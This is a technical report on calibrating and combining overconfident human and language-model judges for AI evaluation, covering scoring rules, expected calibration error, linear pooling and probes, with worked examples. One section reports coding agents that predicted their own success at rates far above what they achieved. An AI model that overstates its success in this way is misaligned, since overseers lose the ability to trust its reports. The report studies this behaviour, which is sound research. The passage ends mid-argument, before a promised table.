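# Combining overconfident judges into calibrated estimates for AI evaluation and risk assessment

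## Judges, confidence and calibration

People who evaluate AI systems or estimate their risks often put one question to several judges and combine the answers into a single number. The judges may be human experts or language models that grade another model's output. Both tend to state more confidence than their record supports, so the combined number usually needs correcting. Most methods for doing this come from weather forecasting, statistics and the psychology of judgment.

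Suppose three language models check an AI system's answer to a chemistry question, and each gives a 95% probability that the answer is correct. In the evaluator's records, answers that all three models rated at 95% were correct 80% of the time. What probability should the evaluator write down?

Averaging does not help, since the average of three 95s is 95. The records support 80%, which is the right answer. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes the same adjustment as a common suggestion for weather forecasts. If it rains on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster quotes 30%, a user should perhaps read "30%" as 20%. The chemistry case is invented but plausible. Seven language models graded students' science answers in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), and 86% of their confidence scores were above 0.8, while the graders were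 right roughly 70 to 78% of the time.

### What calibration means

In this report, a judge is a person or model that answers a question with a verdict, a probability or a range. A panel is the set of judges whose answers the evaluator combines. A judge is calibrated if, for every probability p, the events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, it rains on 30% of the days when a calibrated judge gives a 30% chance of rain.

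An overconfident judge states probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or ranges too narrow, for its accuracy. An underconfident judge's probabilities are too moderate, or its ranges too wide. The simplest measure of overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right. In the chemistry case, that is 95 minus 80, or 15 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) adopts this measure from psychology.

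This subtraction works only when the confidence refers to the answer the judge favours. Suppose a judge gives a 95% probability of being correct to answers that are correct 80% of the time, and equally often gives 5% to answers that are correct 20% of the time. The average stated probability is 50% and half of the answers are correct, so the difference is zero, even though the judge is badly overconfident in both directions.

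A judge's calibration also depends on the cases it is judging. Afrin and Shihab (2026) make this point in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* about model judges that move from one task to another. Michael and colleagues found that the same language model can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A claim that a judge is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set of cases.

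A judge can easily be calibrated without being useful. If half of the answers under review are correct, a judge who gives each one a 50% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help tell good answers from bad ones. The 50% here is the base rate, the probability of the event before taking any judge's evidence into account. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day.

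### Odds and log-odds

Much of the arithmetic of combining judges' estimates is easier in odds than in probabilities. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds, also written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1+e^(−x)).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
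| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

Probabilities below one half mirror those above it, so 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39 and 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39. The step from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small as a probability, but in log-odds it is slightly longer than the step from 0.8 to 0.95. This makes sense because a judge who moves from 0.95 to 0.99 goes from allowing for one error in twenty to allowing for one in a hundred.

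Odds also show why the evaluator in the chemistry case needed a record of the three models reporting 95% together. Suppose the evaluator had only a separate record for each model, and each record showed that when the model reports 95%, the answer is correct 80% of the time. Suppose also that half of all answers are correct, so the odds start at 1 to 1. One report of 95% raises the odds to 4 to 1. If the three models make their mistakes independently, each report multiplies the odds by 4, which gives 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If they are near copies that make the same mistakes, the second and third reports add nothing and the probability stays at 80%. Three overconfident judges can therefore jointly justify a probability above the 95% they each reported or well below it, and their separate records do not show which.

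### Scoring a probability

Since a calibrated judge can be useless, an evaluator needs a measure that takes in both calibration and information. Two are standard. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Log loss is the mean of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both. For a single forecast of 0.95 they come to:

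| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | −ln 0.95 = 0.051 |
| The event does not happen | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 | −ln 0.05 = 2.996 |

Both are proper scoring rules, so a judge gets the best expected score by stating what it believes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory, but a short calculation shows this for the Brier score. If a judge believes the probability is q and states p, its expected score is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², which rearranges to (p−q)² + q(1−q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero only when p equals q, so a judge that exaggerates has a worse expected score.

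The example below shows how the scores treat overconfidence. Half of the answers under review are correct, and a judge sorts the answers into two equal groups, "probably correct" and "probably wrong", and is right 80% of the time in each group. In the top row, the judge does not sort the answers. The other rows differ only in the confidence the judge states for its sorting.

| Stated probability of "correct" | Brier score | Log loss |
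|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.183 | 0.640 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.196 | 0.929 |

A judge whose 0.95 predictions come true 80% of the time is overconfident, but still has a better Brier score than a calibrated judge who always says 0.5. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for assessing and improving predicted probabilities, explains that a proper score splits into calibration loss, which comes from assigning the wrong probabilities, and refinement loss, which comes from assigning the same probability to cases that turn out differently. The overconfident judge's score of 0.1825 is the sum of 0.0225 in calibration loss, which is the 15-point gap squared, and 0.16 in refinement loss. Anyone with good records can remove the calibration loss by reading 0.95 as 0.8. The other judge's score of 0.25 is all refinement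 loss, which this kind of correction can't remove. It therefore makes sense to keep overconfident judges and correct them.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a language model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine problems, about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying 50% every time, and far worse than the 0.093 it would have earned by always giving the true success rate, which nobody knew beforehand. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. For a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, there was a 71% chance that the model had given the solved one the higher probability.

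A score means little without a baseline of this sort. The baseline depends on the questions: ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, which uses multiple-choice questions with four options, compare models with a guesser who always states 25%, is right a quarter of the time and so scores 0.1875. In the paper that introduced the score, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made the comparison with ten rain forecasts. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so these figures are twice what the formula above gives.)

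The Brier score and log loss can rank judges differently. In the table, the judge who says 0.99 beats the judge who always says 0.5 on the Brier score but loses on log loss. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from solar-flare forecasting. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite log loss, which can happen only when a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then occurs. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such an error as unforgivable or to give so much weight to small differences between small probabilities.

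Selten's objection to log loss seems right for someone grading thousands of exam answers, but it is much weaker for catastrophic risks, where people often disagree about whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a million. If the event happened, the Brier score would barely separate those two forecasts (0.998 against 0.999998), while log loss would give them 6.9 and 13.8.

### Verdicts, probabilities and ranges

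The judges discussed so far have given probabilities, but judges often give only a verdict, such as "correct" or "answer A is better than answer B". The evaluator then has to get a confidence estimate separately. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of doing this with model judges: asking the model to state its confidence as a number, asking the same question ten times and taking the share of replies that agree with the majority, and reading the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word.

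None of these confidence measures is a probability of being right until someone has checked it against outcomes. A model can repeat the same mistake ten times out of ten, and its internal probabilities can also be high when it is wrong. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small models decide whether passages were relevant to a search query. The average confidence was above 95% for both right and wrong yes-or-no verdicts.

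Confidence in a verdict is a different quantity from the probability that the answer is correct. A judge who says "incorrect" with confidence 0.9 is giving the answer a 10% chance of being correct. An evaluator who averages that 0.9 with the 0.9 from a judge who said "correct" is treating opposite opinions as if they agreed.

When a question asks for a quantity, a forecaster can give a range and the probability that it contains the true value. Dawid's example is a forecaster who gives 75% probability that the day's highest temperature in Denver will be between 63 and 67 °F. Over many such forecasts, the forecaster is calibrated if 75% of the ranges contain the true value, and overconfident if fewer do. Michael and colleagues instead fixed the width of the range. They had models guess a person's age at death and then state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the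 truth.

A judge can also spread probability over the whole scale. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, use a European Central Bank survey in which economists divide 100% among intervals of a quantity such as next year's inflation. One participant put 15%, 50%, 30% and 5% on four neighbouring intervals, and the true figure fell in the one with 30%. The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to full distributions like this by adding up the Brier score for the event "the quantity is at most x" over every possible x.

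### With and without known answers

How well an evaluator can calibrate judges depends on whether the evaluator can find out who was right. This is often possible in AI evaluation, because mathematics problems have checkable solutions, programs pass or fail their tests, and human graders can label a few hundred answers by hand. The evaluator can then use some of the cases with known answers, called a calibration set, to fit weights and corrections, and keep the others for the final test. The evaluator also needs enough cases to check a judge's stated confidence. After 100 cases, an observed success rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is small enough to reject a claim of 95%. After ten cases, the standard error is about 13 points, and the claim might still be true.

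There are almost no outcomes against which to check forecasts of catastrophic risk. If an expert gives civilisation a 90% chance of surviving the arrival of highly capable AI, there is no record of how often such forecasts come true. Afrin and Shihab prove that no procedure can guarantee calibration for model judges without either known answers from the cases at hand or assumptions about how the judges' scores relate to the truth in those cases. Suppose the judges give identical scores in two situations, but every answer is correct in one and only half are correct in the other. A procedure that uses only the scores must report the same number in both. If it reports 75%, it is off by 25 points in each, and any other number is further off in one of them.

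A lot of practical work falls between these settings. A forecaster of AI progress may have a long record on questions about elections but none on questions about AI. The record is still evidence, but using it means assuming that the forecaster is equally overconfident on both kinds of question. There is some reason to doubt that, because overconfidence depends on how difficult the questions are.

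The evaluator first measures how overconfident each judge is, using cases with known answers or the nearest substitute, and then pools the panel's answers into one probability, by plain averaging or some other rule. The evaluator next moves the pooled probability towards or away from the extremes and allows for errors that the judges share, since ten judges who make the same mistakes are worth little more than one. The last step is to test the result on cases not used in the fitting. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of panels of model judges, follows much the same sequence. It turns the panel's votes into a raw probability, corrects the remaining bias, fits a calibration curve, and reports results only on held-out comparisons. Where no answers are known, the final test is impossible, and the evaluator can support the earlier steps only with argument and records from other questions.

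## Measuring how overconfident a judge is

To measure a judge's overconfidence, an evaluator needs questions with known answers, preferably a few hundred. The judge answers each question and states its confidence. The evaluator marks the answers, groups them by stated confidence, and compares the confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. Here is an invented record of 300 verdicts:

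| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 68 | 2 points |
| 85% | 100 | 75 | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 88 | 7 points |

A calibration curve plots the share of answers that are right against the stated confidence. A calibrated judge's curve follows the diagonal, and this judge's curve runs below it. When judges instead give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a statement is true, an overconfident judge's curve is flatter than the diagonal. It runs below the diagonal for probabilities over 50% and above it for probabilities under 50%.

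Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the curve to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. For the table, the ECE is (2 + 10 + 7)/3 = 6.3 points, or 0.063. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident judge can have the same ECE as an overconfident one. An evaluator should therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, whose sign shows whether the judge is overconfident or underconfident overall.

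### How the bins change the answer

The judge in the table used only three confidence values. If a judge uses many, the evaluator has to group nearby values into bins, and the ECE depends on the bins chosen. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 82% confidence, of which 92 are right, and 100 at 98%, of which 88 are right. With bins ten points wide, each bin has a gap of 10 points and the ECE is 0.10. With a single bin from 80 to 100%, the average confidence and the share right are both 90%, so the ECE is zero.

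Narrow bins can inflate the ECE. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that wide bins can conceal opposite errors, but that sampling adds error to the averages in every bin, and narrow bins hold fewer verdicts to average. Because the ECE adds up absolute gaps, these chance errors don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated judge's confidences all lie near 80% and the evaluator sorts 200 of its verdicts into ten bins of 20, the ECE will average about 0.07 by chance alone. With 2,000 verdicts, it would average about 0.02. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) shows in simulations that this upward bias is worse for better-calibrated models. So it makes little sense to compare ECEs from test sets of very different sizes.

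Researchers choose bins in several ways. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts an equal number of verdicts in each bin so that none is nearly empty, using 11 bins for 1,000 verdicts. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

No binning rule works for every judge. If a judge's probabilities can take any value in some interval, its accuracy could jump between neighbouring values, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proves that no estimator can then guarantee an accurate ECE, however large the sample. The paper proposes a measure without bins. The evaluator sorts the verdicts by confidence, takes each verdict's error (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the confidence), multiplies it by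 the next verdict's error, and averages the products. If the judge is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average zero. Where the judge is overconfident, neighbouring errors both tend to be negative, so the products tend to be positive.

These difficulties matter most when two judges differ by only a few points, because severe miscalibration shows up under almost any binning. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed the ECE of the language model Llama 3 on non-English questions using 10 to 25 bins, and the ECE stayed between 22.8 and 23.3 points.

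ECE can rank a useless judge above an informative one. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, while a forecaster who states each case's true probability has an ECE of at least one third. This can happen when the truthful forecaster never states the same number twice, because each group then holds a single case, and a correct forecast of 70% is always 30 or 70 points away from the outcome. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model that is always highly confident can also have a deceptively low ECE on easy tests. A judge that is right 96% of the time and always says 97% has an ECE of 0.01, but its confidence doesn't help find the 4% of cases it gets wrong.

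The Brier score and log loss avoid this problem, but both mix calibration with accuracy, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as a drawback. A poor score might therefore come from overconfidence or from hard questions. It makes sense to report both a proper score, to show whether the judge's numbers are useful, and the calibration curve, to show how to correct them.

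### How many verdicts are enough

In the table above, the judge was right in 88 of the 100 verdicts it gave at 95%, a shortfall of 7 percentage points. If the true rate is 95%, the share right among 100 verdicts has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/100), or 2.2 percentage points, so the shortfall is about 3.2 standard errors. The bell-curve approximation is poor this close to 100%, so it is better to calculate the chance of such a shortfall exactly from the binomial distribution. A calibrated judge would get 88 or fewer right about 0.4% of the time, which makes the claim of 95% hard to defend.

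Twenty verdicts with about the same accuracy are weak evidence of overconfidence. The standard error is 4.9 points, so the same 7-point shortfall is 1.4 standard errors. A calibrated judge would get 18 or fewer of the 20 right about 26% of the time, and 17 or fewer about 8% of the time.

Measuring how overconfident a judge is takes more data than showing that it is overconfident. If a judge gets 88 of 100 answers right when it states 95% confidence, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on such answers runs from about 80% to 93%. An evaluator who then reads the judge's "95%" as 88% is using the best single estimate, but the right figure could easily be 83% or 92%.

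The evidence is weaker than this arithmetic suggests when an evaluator checks many bins or when the test set rewords the same questions. If an evaluator tests ten bins of a calibrated judge, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look miscalibrated. Twenty rewordings of five questions provide less evidence than twenty independent questions, because a judge that gets one version of a question wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

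### Noise and stable bias

Random errors alone can make a judge look overconfident. Suppose a judge sees two equally common kinds of answer, one with a 90% chance of being correct and one with a 10% chance. It usually reports the right figure, but a quarter of the time, at random, it reports the other one. Of the answers it rates at 90%, three quarters have a 90% chance of being correct and one quarter have a 10% chance, so 70% turn out to be correct and the judge looks overconfident. But if the evaluator groups the same reports by the answers' true chances, the answers with a 90% chance have an average rating of 70%, and the judge looks underconfident.

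Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this effect to explain a contradiction in psychology. Experiments that grouped people's estimates by the objective probability had generally found underconfidence, and experiments that grouped outcomes by the estimate had found overconfidence. They reanalysed three studies and found both results in the same data. They then reproduced the pattern with a model in which people form a true judgement and random error alters it before they report a number.

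The distinction matters because averaging removes only the noise. If the judge above rates the same good answer many times, its average rating approaches 70%. That average is too moderate but no longer overconfident, and the evaluator can now tell good answers from bad ones. However, a judge that reports 98% for every answer with a 90% chance of being correct will still average 98% after a thousand repetitions. Fixing this requires a correction fitted to known answers, or some outside reason to distrust the judge.

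An evaluator can estimate how much of a judge's overconfidence comes from noise by asking the same questions again and checking how much overconfidence remains after averaging the answers. In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) asked 64 people for probabilities that statements about which of two American cities was larger were true. Each pair of cities came up four times. Single estimates had an average Brier score of 0.252, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Averaging two estimates by the same person lowered the score only to 0.250, while averaging estimates by two different people lowered it to 0.234. Ariely and colleagues also describe a separate analysis of part of the data, which found that most participants were still overconfident after a correction for random error. Most of the overconfidence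 in this experiment was therefore stable, although some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look less noisy than they were.

The same test works on a language model only if its replies can vary. A model set to always choose its most likely next word will normally give the same reply each time, so asking again adds no information. Rewording the question is a better test in that case, since it shows whether the model's confidence depends on incidental details of phrasing.

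### What experiments found about people

People who choose between two answers and say they are 90% sure are typically right 70 to 80% of the time. But in the research that Ariely and colleagues review, people tend to be underconfident on subjects where they get more than about 75% of questions right, and overconfident on harder ones. American weather forecasters are another exception, since it rains about as often as their stated probabilities imply.

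The choice of questions can create some of the overconfidence. The psychologists Peter Juslin and Anders Winman had Swedish students compare countries by population, area and similar measures. When the experimenters picked the countries at random, the students favoured the right answer 82% of the time and were reasonably well calibrated. When other volunteers had picked questions they thought would test general knowledge well, the students favoured the right answer only 65% of the time. Their average confidence was the same in both conditions, so they were overconfident on the chosen questions. An evaluator who fills a calibration set with tricky cases can likewise overestimate the judge's overconfidence, and will then overcorrect the judge on ordinary cases. Random selection doesn't guarantee good calibration, though, since people were overconfident about the American cities, which were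 also selected at random.

In the studies that Han and Budescu review, people's ranges are also too narrow on the whole. The psychologists Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly believing oneself better than others, and this excessive precision. They conclude that excessive precision is the most persistent.

### Getting a confidence from a model

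The easiest way to find out how confident a language model is in an answer is to ask for a number. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions of general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The models used very little of the scale, with each model's three most common numbers making up between 78 and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it gave 95.

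This clustering lets the evaluator treat each common number as its own group, which avoids most of the trouble with bins. But a model that gives a confidence of 100 two thirds of the time is not distinguishing between the questions in that group at all. Dai and Wang found that on a scale from 0 to 20, the models' confidence separated right from wrong answers somewhat more sharply. A scale from 60 to 100 made things worse, because the models' ratings stayed bunched near the top.

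Besides stated confidence, Tian and colleagues tested word probabilities and the agreement between repeated replies. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also use a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside the network to estimate the chance that a verdict is correct. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on models that write out their reasoning and then choose the better of two responses. The probe's input is the model's internal state at the last word of its output, and training adjusts the formula to minimise the Brier score on verdicts that the researchers had already marked right or wrong.

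They trained the probes on parts of a dataset called PPE and tested them on the rest, and on two collections the probes had not seen, JudgeBench and RewardBench. These are the ECEs for one of the judges, Qwen 32B:

| Source of the confidence | PPE, questions with correct answers | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Share of ten replies that agree with the majority | 0.137 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
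| Linear probe | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.106 |

The probe was much better on the first two collections but worse on the third, RewardBench. RewardBench is easy, so the judge's usual high confidence was about right and the probe was too cautious. Repeated sampling took ten times as much compute as a single reply and was less reliable than asking the judge how confident it was. On JudgeBench, repeated sampling made the Llama judges overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident, so a correction that suits one family of models could make another's calibration worse.

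The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on thousands of marked verdicts and the other methods were not. The study doesn't test how much of their lead would remain if the evaluator used the same verdicts to correct the model's stated confidence, but it does report how well each method ranks verdicts, which this correction would not change. For a random pair of one right and one wrong JudgeBench verdict, the probe on Qwen 32B gave the right one the higher confidence 71% of the time, compared with 69% for stated confidence. On Llama 70B, the figure was 58% for both. Most of the probes' advantage therefore seems to be better calibration, which an evaluator with marked verdicts could get more easily by correcting stated confidence.

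Word probabilities did worse than stated confidence on this test for all seven judges, scoring 44 to 64%, where 50% is guessing. A likely reason is that once a model has argued for response A, it is almost certain to write "A" next, whether or not the argument was good.

### Agents predicting their own success

Judging a long piece of work is harder for a model than judging a single answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro to agents built on three models. They had other agents, built on the same model as the programmer, estimate the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, before any work began. Others reviewed the finished change, and some of these were told to look for bugs before giving a number. None could run the tests that decided the outcome.

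| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, lower of the estimates before and after the work | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| ECE, review that looks for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Brier score, review that looks for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
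| Brier score for always stating the share solved | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

With 100 tasks, the share solved has a standard error of about 5 points, so gaps of 34 to 55 points are far too large to be explained by chance. The sample is too small to show which method best distinguishes successes from failures, and the intervals for those comparisons overlap heavily.

Taking the lower of two estimates reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but hardly helped with Gemini, whose estimates before the work averaged 99%. Kaddour and colleagues explain that the more cautious estimate is usually correct when the two disagree. This is to be expected when most tasks fail. The rule can only lower an estimate or leave it unchanged, so it helps an overconfident judge and would hurt an underconfident one. It also lost information, since Claude's estimates before the work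 ranked a success above a failure 64% of the time and the lower-of-two estimates did so only 54% of the time.

Looking for bugs helped more, though it lowered GPT's confidence by almost the same amount on successes and failures (11 and 12 points). Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which suggests that the reviewers were finding real faults, but the difference could be due to chance. Even these reviews had worse Brier scores than a constant estimate of 50%.

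Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews, which fits a curve that turns stated probabilities into observed frequencies. The ECE fell to 0.01, which is less impressive than it sounds. On 100 new tasks, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance, so the correction was probably fitted to the tasks it was tested on. Because the original reviews gave a success a higher probability than a failure only 58% of the time, most of the corrected estimates must also lie close to 35%, the share of tasks solved.

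## When averaging overconfident judges gives a calibrated result

Once an evaluator knows how overconfident the judges are, the simplest next step is to average their answers. Averaging is sometimes enough to calibrate the result, but it can also leave the panel as overconfident as its members or make it underconfident.

In the earlier example of models that check chemistry answers, half of the answers are correct. Each model gives every answer either a 95% or a 5% probability of being correct, and is right 80% of the time. The table compares models that make their mistakes independently with copies that all make the same mistakes.

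| Panel | Probabilities given | Average | Share of such answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Two independent judges | 95%, 95% | 95% | 94% |
| | 95%, 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Three independent judges | 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 98.5% |
| | 95%, 95%, 5% | 65% | 80% |
| Three copies of one judge | 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 80% |

The individual judges are equally overconfident in every row. Averaging two independent judges gives an almost perfectly calibrated estimate, and averaging three gives an underconfident one. Averaging three copies of the same judge is as overconfident as using just one.

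### Averaging judges who are already calibrated

Averaging judges who are already calibrated can give an underconfident result. Suppose two independent judges each say 80% or 20%, and the side they favor is right 80% of the time. When both say 80%, the average is 80%, but 94% of those answers are correct. Each judge says 80% because its evidence is incomplete. The other judge's evidence fills in some of what is missing, but averaging doesn't raise the estimate to reflect that.

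A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean of judges' probabilities. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that if calibrated judges sometimes give different probabilities, their linear pool is not calibrated for any choice of positive weights.

The proof for a yes-or-no event is short. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let pᵢ be judge i's probability and wᵢ the judge's weight, so the pooled probability is p̄ = Σ wᵢpᵢ. E[…] is the average over all cases.

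1. When a calibrated judge states pᵢ, the event happens a fraction pᵢ of the time, so E[Y pᵢ] = E[pᵢ²].
2. Taking the weighted average over the judges gives E[Y p̄] = E[Σ wᵢpᵢ²].
3. An average of squares exceeds the square of the average by the spread around it: Σ wᵢpᵢ² = p̄² + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)².
4. So E[Y p̄] = E[p̄²] + D, where D = E[Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)²] is the judges' average disagreement.

If the pool were calibrated, step 1 would apply to it as well, and E[Y p̄] would equal E[p̄²]. This requires D to be zero, which means the judges always agree.

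The last line also shows the direction of the error, since it rearranges to E[(Y − p̄)p̄] = D. The gap Y − p̄ averages zero over all cases, so its product with p̄ can be positive on average only if the pool is underconfident, meaning that events tend to happen more often than p̄ when p̄ is high and less often than p̄ when it is low.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to forecasts of quantities, where the pool is a weighted mixture of the judges' distributions. The proof uses the fraction of a forecast distribution that lies below the true value. For a calibrated forecaster, this fraction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. For an overconfident forecaster, the true value falls in the tails too often, so the fraction is more often near 0 or 1 and its variance is larger than 1/12.

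The pool's fraction is the weighted average of the members' fractions. The variance of an average is never larger than that of its most variable component, and it is smaller unless the components are perfectly correlated. When calibrated members differ, the variance of the pool's fraction is therefore below 1/12, and the truth falls near the middle of the pool's distribution too often. Hora proved in 2004 that mixing two calibrated distributions produces an uncalibrated one. Gneiting and Ranjan proved this for any number of forecasts and showed that the mixture is always too wide.

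Gneiting and Ranjan describe several groups of weather forecasters who pooled roughly calibrated temperature forecasts and found the results too wide. One group got its best fit by shrinking the individual distributions, in one case to 65% of their original width. But when the individual distributions are too narrow, the width that pooling adds helps correct this, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools have done so well in applications.

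### How much difference disagreement makes

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) works out how underconfident such a pool is. The result covers the Brier score, squared error and the continuous ranked probability score, but not log loss.

If a forecaster's stated probability p is correct, their expected Brier score is p(1−p). A forecaster is overconfident if their actual score is worse than this, and underconfident if it is better. Krüger proved that if the judges' actual scores match their expected scores on average, a linear pool of their forecasts scores better than its expected score by 2D, where D is the judges' average disagreement.

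For example, the two judges who give 80% or 20% disagree on 32% of answers. When they disagree, each is 30 points from the average, so D is 0.32 × 0.3², or 0.029. The pool's own probabilities imply a score of 0.189, but its actual score is 0.131, which is better by 0.058.

Disagreement counts twice. It pulls the average towards the middle, which makes the pool's expected score higher than the judges' average expected score by D. It also makes the pool's actual score better than the judges' average actual score by D.

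The second effect is a good reason to average even when averaging ruins calibration. Each of these judges is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.160, but the pool scores better, at 0.131, despite not being perfectly calibrated. In one of Krüger's simulations, with three equally good and well-calibrated forecasters, equal weights made the linear pool as underconfident as any weighting could, but still produced the best linear pool.

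The same two steps also work for overconfident judges. Measure overconfidence as the actual Brier score minus the expected one, and they give:

overconfidence of the pool = average overconfidence of the judges − 2D

Averaging therefore reduces overconfidence by 2D, and the result depends on how overconfident the judges were to begin with. If a chemistry judge always gives probabilities of 95% or 5%, its forecasts imply an expected score of 0.0475. Its actual score is 0.1825, so its overconfidence is 0.135. For two independent judges like this, D is 0.065, which leaves an overconfidence of only 0.005. For three, D is 0.086, and the pool is underconfident by 0.038. Copies of the same judge never disagree, so D is zero and all of the overconfidence remains.

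In the 80% example, the pool is underconfident only on questions where the judges agree. When they disagree, it gives 50%, which is exactly right. Disagreements on other questions matter because they are a sign that the judges make separate mistakes, which is why their agreement is so informative.

Forecasters sometimes disagree too little for averaging to add much uncertainty. Krüger pooled two forecasts of American inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from a statistical model. Disagreement made up on average 7% of the pool's stated uncertainty for the current quarter and 3% for a year ahead. Tests found no clear miscalibration at either horizon. But the current-quarter figure rose to 47% in late 2008, during the financial crisis, and to 52% in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic hit. In both quarters the survey was more accurate, because its respondents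 had more recent information than the model used.

For each of four exchange rates, Krüger also pooled ten forecasts based on different lengths of past data. The pools were clearly underconfident for the Canadian dollar and the British pound, but not for the euro or the yen.

### When the two errors cancel

When judges forecast a quantity, a simple model shows how correlated their errors must be for averaging to fix their overconfidence.

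Suppose K judges each forecast a new AI model's test score as a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The centres of these distributions differ from the true score by errors with mean zero and variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation r. A judge is overconfident if s² is less than v.

The squared error of the average centre is, on average,

v(r + (1−r)/K)

Averaging leaves the part of the error that the judges share, rv, unchanged and divides the rest by the number of judges.

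The variance of the pool is the variance that each judge states plus the scatter of the judges' centres around their average. The scatter is whatever part of v averaging removes, so the pool's variance is, on average,

s² + (1−1/K)(1−r)v

The pool has the right spread if these two expressions are equal, which happens when

s²/v = 2r − 1 + 2(1−r)/K

The table gives the pool's results at three levels of correlation for five judges who are typically off by 10 points (v = 100) but state a standard deviation of only 6 points (s² = 36).

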